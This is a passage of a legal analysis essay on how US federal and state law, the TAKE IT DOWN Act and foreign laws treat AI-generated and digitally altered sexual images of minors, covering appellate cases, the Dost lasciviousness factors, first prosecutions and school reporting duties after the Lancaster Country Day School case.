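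Six years later the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had to choose between these approaches. A repair technician had found altered images on Clifford Mecham's computer, and police recovered more than 30,000 files that used the faces of his granddaughters. In *United States v. Mecham* (Costa 2020), the court held that altered images are unprotected because they depict an identifiable child. Costa thought one paragraph in a case about animal cruelty was not enough to displace two decades of decisions that had relied on harm to children's reputations and feelings. He also noted that federal law has long covered pictures that record no sexual abuse. In one Fifth Circuit case, a man was convicted after filming his stepdaughters with a hidden bathroom camera and cropping the images. If only records of abuse were unprotected, convictions like his would also be invalid.

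The hidden-camera argument correctly shows that child pornography need not record an assault, but it doesn't fully cover Mecham's case. The man with the camera filmed the children's own bodies, whereas Mecham used only their faces. Costa also had to establish that a false picture harms a child in much the same way as a true one, and for that he relied on the Supreme Court's 2002 remark and on the other appeals courts. The Supreme Court declined to hear Mecham's appeal.

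Mecham did win a new sentencing hearing. The trial judge had raised his sentencing range because the material portrayed sadistic conduct. Fifth Circuit precedent allows that increase only if an image appears to show pain being inflicted at the time, so distress a child feels later does not count. His advisory range fell from 97–121 months to 63–78 months.

The choice of theory matters most in cases unlike Anderson's. In the Second, Fifth and Sixth Circuits, an image that fits the definition has no protection, and prosecutors need not justify the ban for each defendant. In the Eighth Circuit, a court must ask whether punishing the defendant's particular conduct is necessary. That was easy to show in Anderson's case because Anderson sent a sexual image to the child it depicted. It would be much harder to show if a defendant had only kept such an image privately, a question Anderson's appeal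 did not present.

### An image nobody else sees

New Hampshire's highest court had considered possession without distribution in 2008. Marshall Zidel, a photographer at a summer camp, gave the camp's director three discs, one of which contained altered images of girls from the camp. He told police the images were his "personal fantasy". In *State v. Zidel*, Duggan (2008), writing for a two-to-one majority, reversed his possession convictions. The court reasoned that distribution might harm the girls, but that possession alone did not, because they neither took part in making the pictures nor knew of them. Any harm depended on a further act, which the state could punish separately. Zidel accepted that the state could ban distribution.

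The federal judges who disagreed distinguished the case without fully answering its reasoning. Restani noted that Hotaling had labeled his files with the girls' names and a web address and had coded them for publication. This put his pictures a step closer to distribution than Zidel's, although nothing showed that he had put them online. Sutton wrote that New Hampshire's law was meant to prevent the use of children in live sexual performances, while Congress also meant to protect children's privacy and reputations.

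Boland had argued that an altered image harms a child only if the child finds out about it. Sutton replied that a collector of real child pornography could say the same, and that the existence of the pictures would haunt the girls even if they never saw them. The trial judge had already found nothing in the damages law to suggest that children must know about an image to be injured by it, according to Verrilli, Delery and colleagues' *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, which the government filed when Boland went to the Supreme Court.

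The comparison with a collector is weaker than it looks, because a photograph of abuse records something that has already happened to the child, whoever looks at it, while an altered image shows something that never happened. The analogy with defamation also works against Sutton here, since a false statement normally becomes defamatory only when someone communicates it to another person. Until then, it can't damage anyone's reputation.

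An image that only its maker ever sees doesn't harm the child's reputation, and it causes emotional harm only if the child learns of it, perhaps from the police. Two other concerns do apply. One is that the file could leak, and a leaked copy cannot be recalled. But in 2002 the Supreme Court refused to let the government ban speech because of what someone might later do with it. The second concern is that the maker has used a child's likeness for sexual purposes without permission, which is wrong whether or not anybody discovers it. Restani came close to this view when she wrote of girls exploited by a trusted adult. It is probably the best ground for punishing unseen images, but the Supreme Court has never held that it is enough.

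Few cases involve purely private possession. Zidel handed over his own disc, Mecham took his computer to a repair shop and had emailed some videos to his eldest granddaughter, and Boland showed his exhibits in court. Anyone who uses an online nudify app has also sent the child's photograph to the company that runs it. In a footnote, Costa left open whether *Stanley v. Georgia*, which protects the right to keep obscene material at home, might protect a person charged only with private possession of altered images, because Mecham had not argued the point. Defendants are more likely to argue it after *Anderegg*, but the government could respond that the images depict a real child, which it could not do in that case.

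### Federal cases involving AI

The defendants in these rulings had used ordinary editing software, not generative AI, usually to place a child's face on an adult's body. Federal prosecutors have since applied the same definition to images made with newer tools. In November 2023 a judge in North Carolina sentenced David Tatum, a child psychiatrist in Charlotte, to 40 years in prison after a jury convicted him of producing, transporting and possessing child pornography. The Justice Department said he had used a web-based AI application to turn clothed photographs of minors into child pornography. He had also secretly filmed a minor undressing and showering, so his sentence gives little indication of what the AI images alone would have brought.

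In 2024 a Pennsylvania man with an earlier sex offense conviction was sentenced to more than 14 years in prison for possessing nude and sexually explicit pictures edited to show child actors' faces, which the Justice Department called deepfakes. His record accounts for part of the sentence, but possessing altered images can bring a long sentence even without a charge of making or sharing them.

Both defendants were adults, and both had done something else that made prosecution more likely. Federal prosecutors face different questions when a pupil runs one classmate's photograph through an app, the first being whether the resulting image is child pornography.

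### When a fake nude is not child pornography

A picture of an identifiable minor falls under section 2256(8)(C) only if it shows sexually explicit conduct. The law defines this as any of four kinds of sexual act, real or simulated, or "lascivious exhibition of the anus, genitals, or pubic area". "Lascivious" means roughly the same as lewd. Pictures made by nudify apps usually show no sexual act, so prosecutors have to rely on the "lascivious exhibition" category. A fake that shows only a girl's bare breasts doesn't qualify, since breasts are not on the list.

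A picture that shows the genitals is not automatically lascivious. The Supreme Court said in *Ferber* that nudity "without more" is protected expression, and parents, doctors and artists have innocent reasons to photograph naked children. To decide whether an image is lascivious, most federal courts use six factors from *United States v. Dost*, a 1986 decision by a trial court in California. The table applies them to a school photograph of a clothed pupil that an app has altered to make her appear naked.

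| *Dost* factor | The nudified school photograph |
|---|---|
| Whether the genitals or pubic area are the focal point | Usually not, because whoever took the original was photographing a person or a group |
| Whether the setting is sexually suggestive | No, for a classroom, a playing field or a team picture |
| Whether the child is in an unnatural pose, or in clothing inappropriate for their age | The pose is ordinary, though a prosecutor can argue that nakedness in such a place is itself unnatural |
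| Whether the child is fully or partly clothed, or nude | Nude |
| Whether the picture suggests coyness or willingness to engage in sexual activity | No, if the original expression remains |
| Whether someone intended or designed the picture to elicit a sexual response | Depends on the maker, whose messages may be the best evidence |

The factors are a guide, and a jury need not find all or even most of them. But nudity is the only factor clearly present in the fake, and nudity alone is not enough. Whether the fake is child pornography therefore probably depends on the sixth factor, which judges dispute most.

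In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Selig, a public defender, asked the Supreme Court in January 2026 to review William Dahl's conviction, so he had reason to make the disagreement among the federal circuits look large. By his account, nine circuits, and perhaps a tenth, use at least some of the factors. The Eighth and Ninth let the maker's sexual purpose weigh heavily, even when the child in the picture is behaving innocently. The First, Second and Third consider purpose only to help judge the other five factors and the picture itself. The Sixth admits evidence about the circumstances in which the pictures were taken, including the defendant's statements about them, but excludes evidence of the defendant's general character.

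By contrast, the D.C. Circuit rejected the factors as a definition in *United States v. Hillie* (2022). It held that "lascivious exhibition" describes what the minor is shown doing, regardless of the photographer's purpose. The Seventh Circuit discourages routine use of the factors and leaves the phrase to the jury's common sense. In a 2026 case, the government conceded that the circuits disagree but called the conflict narrow.

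In *United States v. Matthew McCoy* (2024), the trial judge had told jurors that they must consider the "overall content of the material" and could use the factors to do so. Eleven judges of the Eighth Circuit reviewed the case and let the instruction stand by a vote of six to five. The dissenters wanted the court to abandon its precedents approving such instructions. The following year the court applied the factors in the case of Dahl, who had received a photograph of a minor from the minor's mother. His lawyers argued that nothing in the picture itself distinguished it from one taken for a doctor. The court found that a reasonable judge could distinguish the two, based on his conversations with the mother.

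Robert Hutton hid a camera in his bathroom and recorded his 14-year-old stepdaughter naked. He argued on appeal that the images were not lascivious, but the Ninth Circuit affirmed his conviction in November 2025, according to the law blog Devin's Digest (2025). Judge Susan Graber agreed with the result but wrote that the circuit's case law on "lascivious" was far from the text of the statute. In February 2026, Hutton asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to the government's *Brief for the Respondent* (2026).

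*Hutton* helps prosecutors in cases involving nudified photographs, because a girl being secretly filmed is behaving as innocently as a girl in a class picture. In both cases, the sexual purpose comes from someone else. It should not matter that the app invented the body, because the definition covers simulated conduct and pictures made to "appear" to show a minor. In the Eighth or Ninth Circuit, a message showing that the maker wanted the picture for sexual use could therefore be enough to bring it within the law. In the D.C. Circuit, the same picture would almost certainly fall outside the law. In the Sixth, a judge would first have to decide whether evidence about the "taking" of an image includes what someone said while altering it months later.

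A pupil who made the picture to humiliate a classmate might escape liability under the sixth factor, while one who made it for his own arousal would not. The first is likely to be worse for the girl, because humiliating her involves showing the picture to others. The courts that upheld the ban on altered images relied on damage to a child's reputation and feelings, and a plain fake nude passed around a school causes the same damage. But the definition of sexually explicit conduct, which Congress wrote mainly with real photographs in mind, covers images based on how sexual they are, regardless of that damage. The federal child obscenity statute doesn't fill the gap, because it also requires sexually explicit conduct and adds the test for obscenity.

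Legislatures can avoid the problem by making nudity sufficient. Under the New Hampshire Criminal Code's *Child Sexual Abuse Images* chapter, creating a nude or partly nude image of an identifiable child for "prurient purposes" has been a felony since January 1, 2026. The offense covers realistic fakes and a girl's exposed nipple, and it requires no sexual act or lascivious display. New Hampshire had already extended its older law to altered images of identifiable children soon after *Zidel*. The new offense applies even if only the maker sees the picture, so another defendant could raise the constitutional question from *Zidel*. The law defines prurient purposes as sexual gratification or arousal from viewing the image, so a pupil who says he did it only to embarrass someone may have a defense. At the federal level, the TAKE IT DOWN Act narrows this gap by punishing the publication of a fake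 nude of a minor, including one made to humiliate.

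## The new criminal statutes

Many older state laws on child pornography required prosecutors to prove that a real child was used to make the picture, so a charge based on an AI image could fail. The district attorney of Ventura County, California, said this rule had kept his office from prosecuting eight cases involving AI images between December 2023 and September 2024. Maine also had a loophole, which came to light in the summer of 2025 after a man used AI to manipulate pictures of children, according to Davis (2026), in *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images*. Most states have now changed their laws in some way, but they define the crime differently, so owning a picture that is a felony in Texas may break no state law in New Hampshire.

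### What legislatures have to decide

New Hampshire's offense of creating nude images covers only images of identifiable children, not invented ones. This makes it similar to the federal ban on altered images, which most appeals courts have upheld. Many other states have amended their laws so that prosecutors need not show that anyone used a real child, according to *Explicit Images*, a guide from the law school of Washington University in St. Louis.

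The Supreme Court held in 2002 that synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene, so a law that covers invented children needs a limit. Texas limited its law to obscene material. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 20*, in force since September 1, 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly possess, promote or open for viewing obscene material with a depiction that "appears to be of a child younger than 18", whether the picture shows an actual child, a cartoon or an AI creation. Texas law defines "promote" broadly enough to include manufacturing.

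Florida's 2024 offense of "generated child pornography" covers a computer-made image of a fictitious person whom a reasonable viewer would take for a real child engaged in sexual conduct. Prosecutors don't have to prove obscenity, which makes a conviction easier to win but harder to defend on appeal.

The Texas approach covers drawings, while the Florida approach mostly excludes them. Shortly after SB 20 took effect, a comic shop in Weslaco, Texas, removed early issues of the Japanese series *Dragon Ball* because the hero appears naked in them as a child. The law did not require this, since a comic scene of a naked boy is not obscene. But a jury decides obscenity by local standards, and only after someone has been charged with a felony, so a cautious shopkeeper will probably remove more than a court would punish.

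Two bills signed in 2024, AB 1831 and SB 1381, extended California's existing child pornography laws to digitally altered and AI-generated material from January 1, 2025. Amending an old law is simpler than writing a new one, and it keeps the existing penalties and sex-offender registration. The drawback is that the old offenses were written for pictures of real children, which is why the possession offense did not require obscenity.

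| Law | Whose image | Must it be obscene? | What it punishes | State of mind | Penalty for a first offense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 20 (2025) | Anyone who appears to be under 18, real or not, cartoons included | Yes | Possessing, viewing, making, sharing | Knowledge | 180 days to 2 years |
| California AB 1831 and SB 1381 (2024) | A person under 18, real or AI-generated | The possession offense they amended had no such test | Possessing, making, sharing | Knowledge | For possession, up to a year in jail, or prison, normally for up to 3 years |
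| Florida, generated child pornography (2024) | A fictitious person who looks like a real child | No | Possessing, viewing, creating | Knowledge or intent, depending on the act | Up to 5 years |
| New Hampshire, creating nude images (2026) | An identifiable real child | No | Creating the image | "Prurient purposes" | A felony |

Penalties can rise sharply for repeat offenders. In Texas, a third conviction for this or a related offense is a second-degree felony and can bring up to 20 years in prison, according to FindLaw's *Possession, Promotion, or Production of Certain Visual Material Appearing to Depict Child*.

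### How many states have a law

Journalists usually quote Enough Abuse, an American campaign against child sexual abuse, for the number of states that have criminalized AI-generated sexual imagery of minors. News From The States reported an early total of 37, and by August 2025 the campaign had counted 45.

The count of 45 covers states that have criminalized AI-generated or AI-modified CSAM, either in a new law or by amending an old one. A state whose law covers only altered pictures of real children therefore counts the same as Texas. If any of the 45 have such a law, fewer than 45 states criminalize wholly synthetic images, and fewer still may criminalize merely possessing them.

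Other trackers count different kinds of laws. MultiState, a government relations firm, counted 28 states that had banned the creation of AI-generated CSAM as of January 2026, according to Davis. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* uses a broader category and lists 46 states with laws on creating or distributing deepfakes as of the same month. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* notes that these laws vary in their penalties and in how they apply to minors.

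Offenders may still face prosecution in states that these counts leave out, because federal law applies in every state and some older state laws already covered altered images.

### Which possession laws are open to challenge

The *Anderegg* decision protects people who keep obscene images of invented children at home. Texas's SB 20 punishes that conduct. In *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026), the radio station WBAP called the ruling a potential constitutional test for SB 20. Texas courts need not follow the Seventh Circuit, but a Texas defendant can make the same argument from *Stanley v. Georgia*, which binds every U.S. court.

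A successful challenge based on *Anderegg* would not strike down SB 20. *Anderegg* was an as-applied challenge, so its reasoning would protect only people charged with keeping or viewing images at home, and only if the images show no real child. Texas could still prosecute people who make or share such images. Online viewing is harder to classify. A court would have to decide whether opening an image without saving it, which the statute covers, is more like watching a film at home, which *Stanley* protects, or receiving obscene material from outside, which it doesn't.

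Wisconsin's 2024 law also punishes possession of obscene material showing a "purported child", and defendants there are already challenging it. Wisconsin is in the Seventh Circuit, but state judges need not follow that court's decisions. A convicted defendant can later ask a federal judge to review the case, but the judge can overturn the conviction only if the state courts unreasonably applied Supreme Court decisions, and *Anderegg* is not a Supreme Court decision. Someone the state has not charged could sue in federal court to block enforcement, and the judge there would have to follow *Anderegg*. But the plaintiff would have to show a credible threat of prosecution, which in practice means telling the court that he has such images or intends to get them.

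An advocate in Missouri, which is also outside the circuit, has raised concerns about the ruling too (Hayes, 2026, *A court's ruling on AI-generated child sexual abuse material*).

Florida's law has a more basic problem because it covers realistic images that are not obscene, which the 2002 decision protects. A defendant there doesn't need to rely on *Anderegg*. The same objection applies to California's amended offenses when the image shows no real child and is not obscene; *Reason* called AB 1831 "constitutionally dubious" while it was still a bill. State courts could save such laws by reading them narrowly. Ohio's supreme court did this with the possession law in *Osborne*, limiting a ban on pictures of naked children to lewd ones, and the US Supreme Court accepted the narrower version.

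New Hampshire's offense is safe from *Anderegg* because it requires a real child, though it remains open to the objection from *Zidel*.

### The crimes in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. Congress took a narrower approach in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, whose criminal provisions took effect when the president signed it on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a crime to use an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable person, with separate offenses for authentic images and "digital forgeries", and for images of adults and minors.

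Under the Act, a digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with AI or any other technology, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". Unlike the federal child pornography definition, this test excludes cartoons and crude cut-and-paste images. But nudity alone is enough, because the Act borrows its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law on civil lawsuits, which includes uncovered genitals and the nipples of girls past puberty as well as sexual conduct. A typical image from a nudify app therefore qualifies whether or not it is "lascivious".

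The Act does not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) suggests that a court might use the dictionary meaning, "to make generally known", and conclude that sending a picture to one person is not publishing it. In a case about a different law, one federal court read the idea more broadly and applied it to direct messages on Twitter. If the word stays ambiguous, judges may choose the reading that favors the defendant.

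The meaning of "publish" matters a great deal in schools, where pupils often share pictures by private message. Posting a fake to a public account is clearly publishing. Sending it to a group chat of thirty classmates probably is too, though a defendant could argue otherwise. A message to one friend is harder to classify. Prosecutors could argue that in defamation law, "publishing" a statement has long meant communicating it to even one other person, a point the research service does not mention. Congress may have had that meaning in mind, since it was writing about harm to people's reputations, but the Act offers no other sign that it did.

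#### A different intent test for minors

For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed, in public or for money, what the image shows. They must also prove that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the publisher intended harm or that harm resulted. For a fake of a minor, they have to prove only that the publisher meant to "abuse, humiliate, harass, or degrade the minor" or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire.

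Dropping consent makes sense, since the law generally gives no effect to a child's consent to a sexual image. But the minors' offense is harder to prove in one respect. Someone who posts a fake of an adult is guilty if it causes harm, whatever he intended. Someone who posts a fake of a 15-year-old and says he only wanted to show his friends how good the software was has a possible defense, however badly she was hurt. Jurors may not believe him, because few people circulate a fake nude of a classmate without knowing that it will humiliate her. Still, the statute requires intent, and knowing that something will happen is different from intending it.

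The Act also treats the victim's age differently from the child pornography law. Its offense involving minors covers an identifiable individual "who is a minor", in the present tense. If someone publishes a fake nude of a 19-year-old woman made from a school photograph taken when she was 17, the adult offense appears to apply. The child pornography definition would still cover the image if it were sexually explicit.

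The Act gives some protection to pupils and parents who pass on a picture to get help. It exempts good-faith reports to police, disclosures made to report unlawful content, and disclosures reasonably intended to help the person shown.

#### Penalties, threats and omissions

Publishing a fake of a minor carries up to three years in prison, compared with two for a fake of an adult. Threatening to publish a fake of a minor to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause distress carries up to 30 months. That offense fits the blackmail cases NCMEC describes and applies even if the offender never carries out the threat. When someone is convicted of publishing, the judge must order them to pay the victim restitution and forfeit the property used in the crime, which could include a phone or laptop.

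The Act does not criminalize making a fake nude and keeping it, or possessing one that someone else made. Until the maker publishes it or threatens to, prosecutors have to rely on the child pornography laws or on state law.

The Act also excludes any image that is already child pornography or an obscene depiction under section 1466A. Congress meant the new offense to cover images that fall short of those more serious crimes, but the exclusion may require a court to decide first whether the image is lascivious, the question on which the federal circuits disagree. A defendant charged under the Act could also argue that his image was child pornography and so falls outside it, though few lawyers would advise this because distributing child pornography carries at least five years in prison.

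Free speech lawyers have criticized the minors' offense. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) objects that it covers nudity and drops constitutional limits found in the CSAM statutes. The objection has some force, since the Supreme Court has said that nudity alone is protected. But the Act requires a harmful or sexual intent and an identifiable victim, and courts have tended to uphold laws with similar limits. The Congressional Research Service counts six state supreme courts that have upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent. Those rulings don't settle whether the Act can cover fakes. Because fakes reveal nothing true about the victim, the government would have to rely more on the damage to her reputation and less on her privacy.

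### The first prosecutions

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. Between December 2024 and June 2025, he harassed at least six women by sending real and AI-generated sexual images to them and people they knew, and by threatening to circulate more. He also made sexual images of boys from his community and posted them online, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in September, as Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

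Headlines overstated the new law's role in Strahler's 15-year sentence. According to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*, the TAKE IT DOWN count was for forgeries of adults, an offense with a two-year maximum. At least 13 years must therefore have come from the other charges, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The Act could not have covered the obscene images of the boys because it excludes whatever section 1466A already covers. It also applied only to what Strahler published in the few weeks between the president signing it and Strahler's arrest that June.

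His guilty plea left some questions about the Act unanswered. One victim could tell the pictures of her were fake, Beck writes, because they looked glossy and mismatched and the body was not like hers. A defense lawyer might have argued that such pictures are not "indistinguishable" from real ones. The better reading is that the test depends on what an ordinary viewer would think, since almost anyone can spot a fake of their own body.

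In May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged two more men over AI nudes that had drawn millions of views (Offenhartz, 2026, *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online*). One allegedly posted fakes of famous women. The other, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women and girls or women he claimed to know, including one album made from high school yearbook pictures. Beck (July 2026) mentions no charge under the offense covering images of minors in any of the three cases.

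The government has also used the Act against websites. In June 2026 it seized two sites that hosted fakes of famous women and replaced their pages with notices citing the law. In October the FBI and French authorities seized two more, which distributed CSAM and deepfakes, and arrested a 25-year-old Frenchman suspected of running them, according to Johnson (2026) in *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites*.

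State laws on child sexual exploitation can produce much longer sentences than the Act's three years. In September 2026 a Georgia judge gave 40 years to a man who had stocked drink machines in a school district. He was convicted on 118 counts for using AI to turn pictures of minors into CSAM, and officials said there were more than 150 victims (Croft, 2026, *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors*). Prosecutors can often charge each image separately, so the number of images can affect the total sentence more than the maximum for any one of them.

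Thorn, the child protection nonprofit, thinks the federal laws are too uneven. Thorn's *The ENFORCE Act* argues for a 2025 bill that would make penalties for AI-generated CSAM more consistent, including the consequences that follow a prison term. The same picture can indeed carry different penalties. Someone who sends a fake nude of a girl around a school can get three years under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but faces at least five if a jury finds the picture lascivious. Harsher penalties for obscene synthetic images would not remove that difference, which comes from the definition of sexually explicit conduct.

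### Countries that do not require a real child

Several other democracies never had to add AI to their laws, because those laws already covered images of children who don't exist. Childlight, a child protection research institute, compared the laws of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, and judged US federal law relatively robust but with a gap for artificial CSAM showing purely fictitious children. Section 1466A fills much of that gap when the images are obscene and someone makes or sends them.

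#### Britain

In England and Wales, Parliament extended the child protection law to "pseudo-photographs" in 1994. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. If it gives the impression that the person shown is a child, the law treats it as showing a child. The prosecution must prove that the image is indecent, which jurors judge by ordinary standards of propriety. This is far easier than proving obscenity under the *Miller* test. Possession carries up to five years in prison, and making or distributing up to ten.

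This is close to the ban on realistic images that Congress wrote in 2003. The British version goes further in practice. English courts have held since 2000 that a person who deliberately downloads an indecent image "makes" it, so the distinction between making and keeping, on which Anderegg's case depends, hardly matters there. Britain also has no equivalent of *Stanley*. Cartoons and other images that don't look like photographs fall under a separate 2009 offense, with a stricter test and a maximum of three years, whereas section 1466A has the same penalties for both.

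The best-known AI case is *R v Nelson*. In October 2024 a judge at Bolton Crown Court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison. Nelson had turned ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, sold them online and taken commissions from people who knew the children. He had also encouraged others to rape children, so his sentence does not show what a British court would give someone who only generated images. Most of what he made would also have been illegal in the United States, because it depicted real children.

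#### Canada

Canada's Criminal Code covers any visual representation of a person who "is or is depicted as being" under 18 and engaged in explicit sexual activity. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada held that "person" includes imaginary people and upheld the ban on possession. Unlike the US courts, it accepted that a reasoned risk of harm to children justified the ban, even without scientific proof that the material causes abuse.

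The Canadian justices made a privacy exception, with diaries and drawings in mind, for a picture or text that a person created alone, holds alone and uses only for himself. Someone who uses an image generator could say that he created the result alone, but the software produced it from other people's pictures, and if he used an online service, the company had a copy too. Canadian courts will probably be reluctant to extend the exception that far. The exception is also the reverse of *Anderegg*, because it protects only what a person made himself, while in the United States the right to possess is settled in one circuit but the right to make is not.

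A Quebec judge had already applied Canada's Criminal Code to AI in 2023, without a new statute, when he sentenced a man to more than three years in prison for making deepfake videos of child sexual abuse. The man received further time for a large collection of other material.

#### South Korea

South Korea changed its law after journalists and campaigners in August 2024 exposed Telegram groups that traded sexual deepfakes, many of them showing pupils and sorted by school. Its general law on sexual deepfakes had punished makers and distributors, but prosecutors had to prove that a maker intended to distribute the fake. In September, the National Assembly removed that requirement, raised the maximum prison sentence for making or distributing a sexual deepfake from five years to seven, and made it a crime to possess, buy, store or view one. Possessing or viewing one carries up to three years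 in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $22,000.

The change mattered most for fakes of adults, because a separate South Korean law on the sexual exploitation of minors already covered images that clearly appear to show a child. Since 2020, possessing or viewing such images had carried a minimum sentence of one year in prison. A 17-year-old in Seoul can therefore commit a crime just by opening a fake nude of a classmate. In the United States, opening the picture is a federal crime only if he knowingly seeks it out and it meets the definition of child pornography, which many fake nudes do not.

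## What schools must do and what they have done

Schools often learn of a fake nude before the police do, because a pupil tells a counselor or a parent phones the office. No single US law sets out how the school must respond. State child-protection law determines whether staff must report the picture. Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in federally funded education, governs how the school treats the girl depicted, and the First Amendment limits how far a public school can punish a pupil for something done at home. All three developed before nudify apps existed, and each can fail to cover an ordinary classroom incident.

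### Handling the picture

It may be illegal for a school to keep the images as evidence. If an altered image meets the federal definition of child pornography, anyone who knowingly keeps a copy commits a crime, and a school administrator is in no position to judge whether a court would call it lascivious. Federal law offers a narrow defense to people who had fewer than three images, showed them to nobody except the police, and promptly destroyed or reported them. An administrator who asks six pupils to forward screenshots would have too many images to qualify. The good-faith exemptions in the TAKE IT DOWN Act don't help, because they apply only to that Act's own offenses.

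In 2008, Virginia prosecutors charged an assistant principal with possessing child pornography after he had a pupil send him a picture he was investigating. A judge dismissed the case the following year because the picture did not meet the legal definition.

The safer course is for staff to write down who has the picture, which account or device it is on and who has seen it, then hold the phone for the police without opening it. Under *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), public school staff may search a pupil's belongings on reasonable suspicion, without the warrant police normally need to search a phone. But the search can't go far beyond what prompted it, and an administrator who scrolls through a phone looking for one picture may see dozens. If the phone stays with its owner, the picture may be deleted within hours.

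### Whether staff must report it

Every state requires teachers to report suspected child abuse, which makes them mandated reporters. A federal grant program makes such laws a condition of funding, but each state writes its own definition of abuse. Many definitions center on harm by a parent or another caretaker, rather than by a classmate, because child-protection agencies exist mainly to decide whether a child is safe at home.

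Pennsylvania's statute shows how the gap arises. It excludes most harm that one child does to another, but staff must report certain listed crimes even when the offender is a child. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2474* (2026), a bill to amend the statute, sets out the old list: rape, three other kinds of sexual assault, indecent assault and indecent exposure. All but the last involve physical contact. Making or sharing sexual images of a child was not on the list.

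A second gap affects wholly synthetic images. The statute protects people under 18, and Mission Kids (2025), a child advocacy center, pointed out in testimony to state senators that it therefore applies only when there is a real child. A teacher who found sexual images of invented children on a colleague's laptop might have had no duty to report them as child abuse.

### The tip at Lancaster Country Day School

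In November 2023, an anonymous tip about a pupil at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, came through Safe2Say Something, a tip line run by the state attorney general's office. According to the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office, the tip named a boy who was rumored to have AI-altered nudes of other pupils and to have sent them through Discord or another messaging app. The school received the tip but did not call the police or ChildLine, the state's child abuse hotline, at the time.

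Accounts of what the school did instead come from the two sides of a lawsuit. The families allege that the school did little more than interview the accused boy, who denied the accusation. They say nobody questioned other pupils, examined a device or told the parents of possible victims. The school says it investigated and reported its findings to the attorney general's office in December 2023, according to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026). Its lawyer argues that the office counts as law enforcement and chose not to refer the tip to local police. In 2024 the attorney general's office said that it passes tips to police or school staff and had done so in this case (Scolforo, *A teen boy has been removed from school*, Associated Press, 2024).

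These accounts can be reconciled, because a school that closes out a tip with the office that sent it has communicated with a law enforcement agency without calling the police or ChildLine. The danger is that each recipient of the tip can assume the other is dealing with it. No court has decided whether the school's investigation was as thin as the families say.

In May 2024 the school received more information about the same allegations, and on June 4 it reported them to ChildLine. It did not separately notify the police, and the criminal investigation began because parents contacted them. The families say the boys kept making images until at least May 2024, six months after the tip.

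Police found 347 images and videos in the boys' private Discord chat. They identified 60 victims, of whom 59 were under 18 and 48 were pupils at the school. Most of the pictures came from the girls' social media accounts.

News of the case spread through the school in November 2024. Parents sued, and the head of school and the board president resigned a day later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Pupils walked out in protest. The school canceled a day of classes and promised to review its reporting procedures, according to WHP 580's *Lancaster County Day School Announces Next Steps After Departures* (2024).

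#### No duty to report

District Attorney Heather Adams announced charges against two boys that December and said she would not charge anyone at the school. Staff were mandated reporters, but she concluded that the law did not require them to report this conduct, because it exempted harm by one child to another except for certain listed crimes, and the boys' alleged crimes were not among them. She urged legislators to change the law.

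Her conclusion is a prosecutor's reading, not a court's, but the text of the statute supports it. She found only that the school had committed no reporting crime, not that it had handled the tip well. Staff could legally have called ChildLine or the police in November 2023.

In March 2026 both boys, by then 16, admitted 59 felonies (The Express, *Lancaster County teenagers admit to using AI to create nude images*, 2026). They acknowledged making about 350 images of at least 59 girls under 18 (Scolforo, *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*, 2026). The juvenile court gave each boy six months' probation and 60 hours of community service, and they must pay $12,000 toward the victims' counseling (Downard, *Punishment handed down to Lancaster County teens who made AI-generated nude photos*, 2026).

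Because the boys admitted the charges, no court had to decide whether Pennsylvania's older child pornography law covered the images. The boys made them before December 2024, when amendments expressly covering AI-generated material took effect. After the hearing, a defense lawyer said the case had raised interesting legal issues that courts would decide "on a different day in a different case." The prosecution had a strong argument under the older law, which covers nudity depicted for a viewer's sexual gratification, a broader test than the federal one. In their messages, the boys had discussed altering pictures for both of them to "enjoy".

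#### Closing the gap

Pennsylvania changed its criminal law first. State senator Tracy Pennycuick, who sponsored the bill, argues in the Pennsylvania Municipal League's *Protecting Children from Being Exploited by AI Technology* (2026) that the old law clearly covered photographs taken with a camera but did not adequately cover altered or computer-made images. The change made it a felony to possess or share AI-generated CSAM, but the reporting law stayed the same for almost two more years. By June 2026 legislators in both parties had bills to fix the reporting law, and the only significant difference between the bills was how long schools would have to wait, according to *Pennsylvania cannot politicize child protection* (2026), a commentary by victim advocates Romeo and Knoll.

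Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro signed House Bill 2474 in late October 2026. The law will require mandated reporters to tell ChildLine of all CSAM they become aware of, including material made by a minor, and the state will pass the reports to police, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026). It takes effect 90 days after signing, according to WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026), which means late January 2027.

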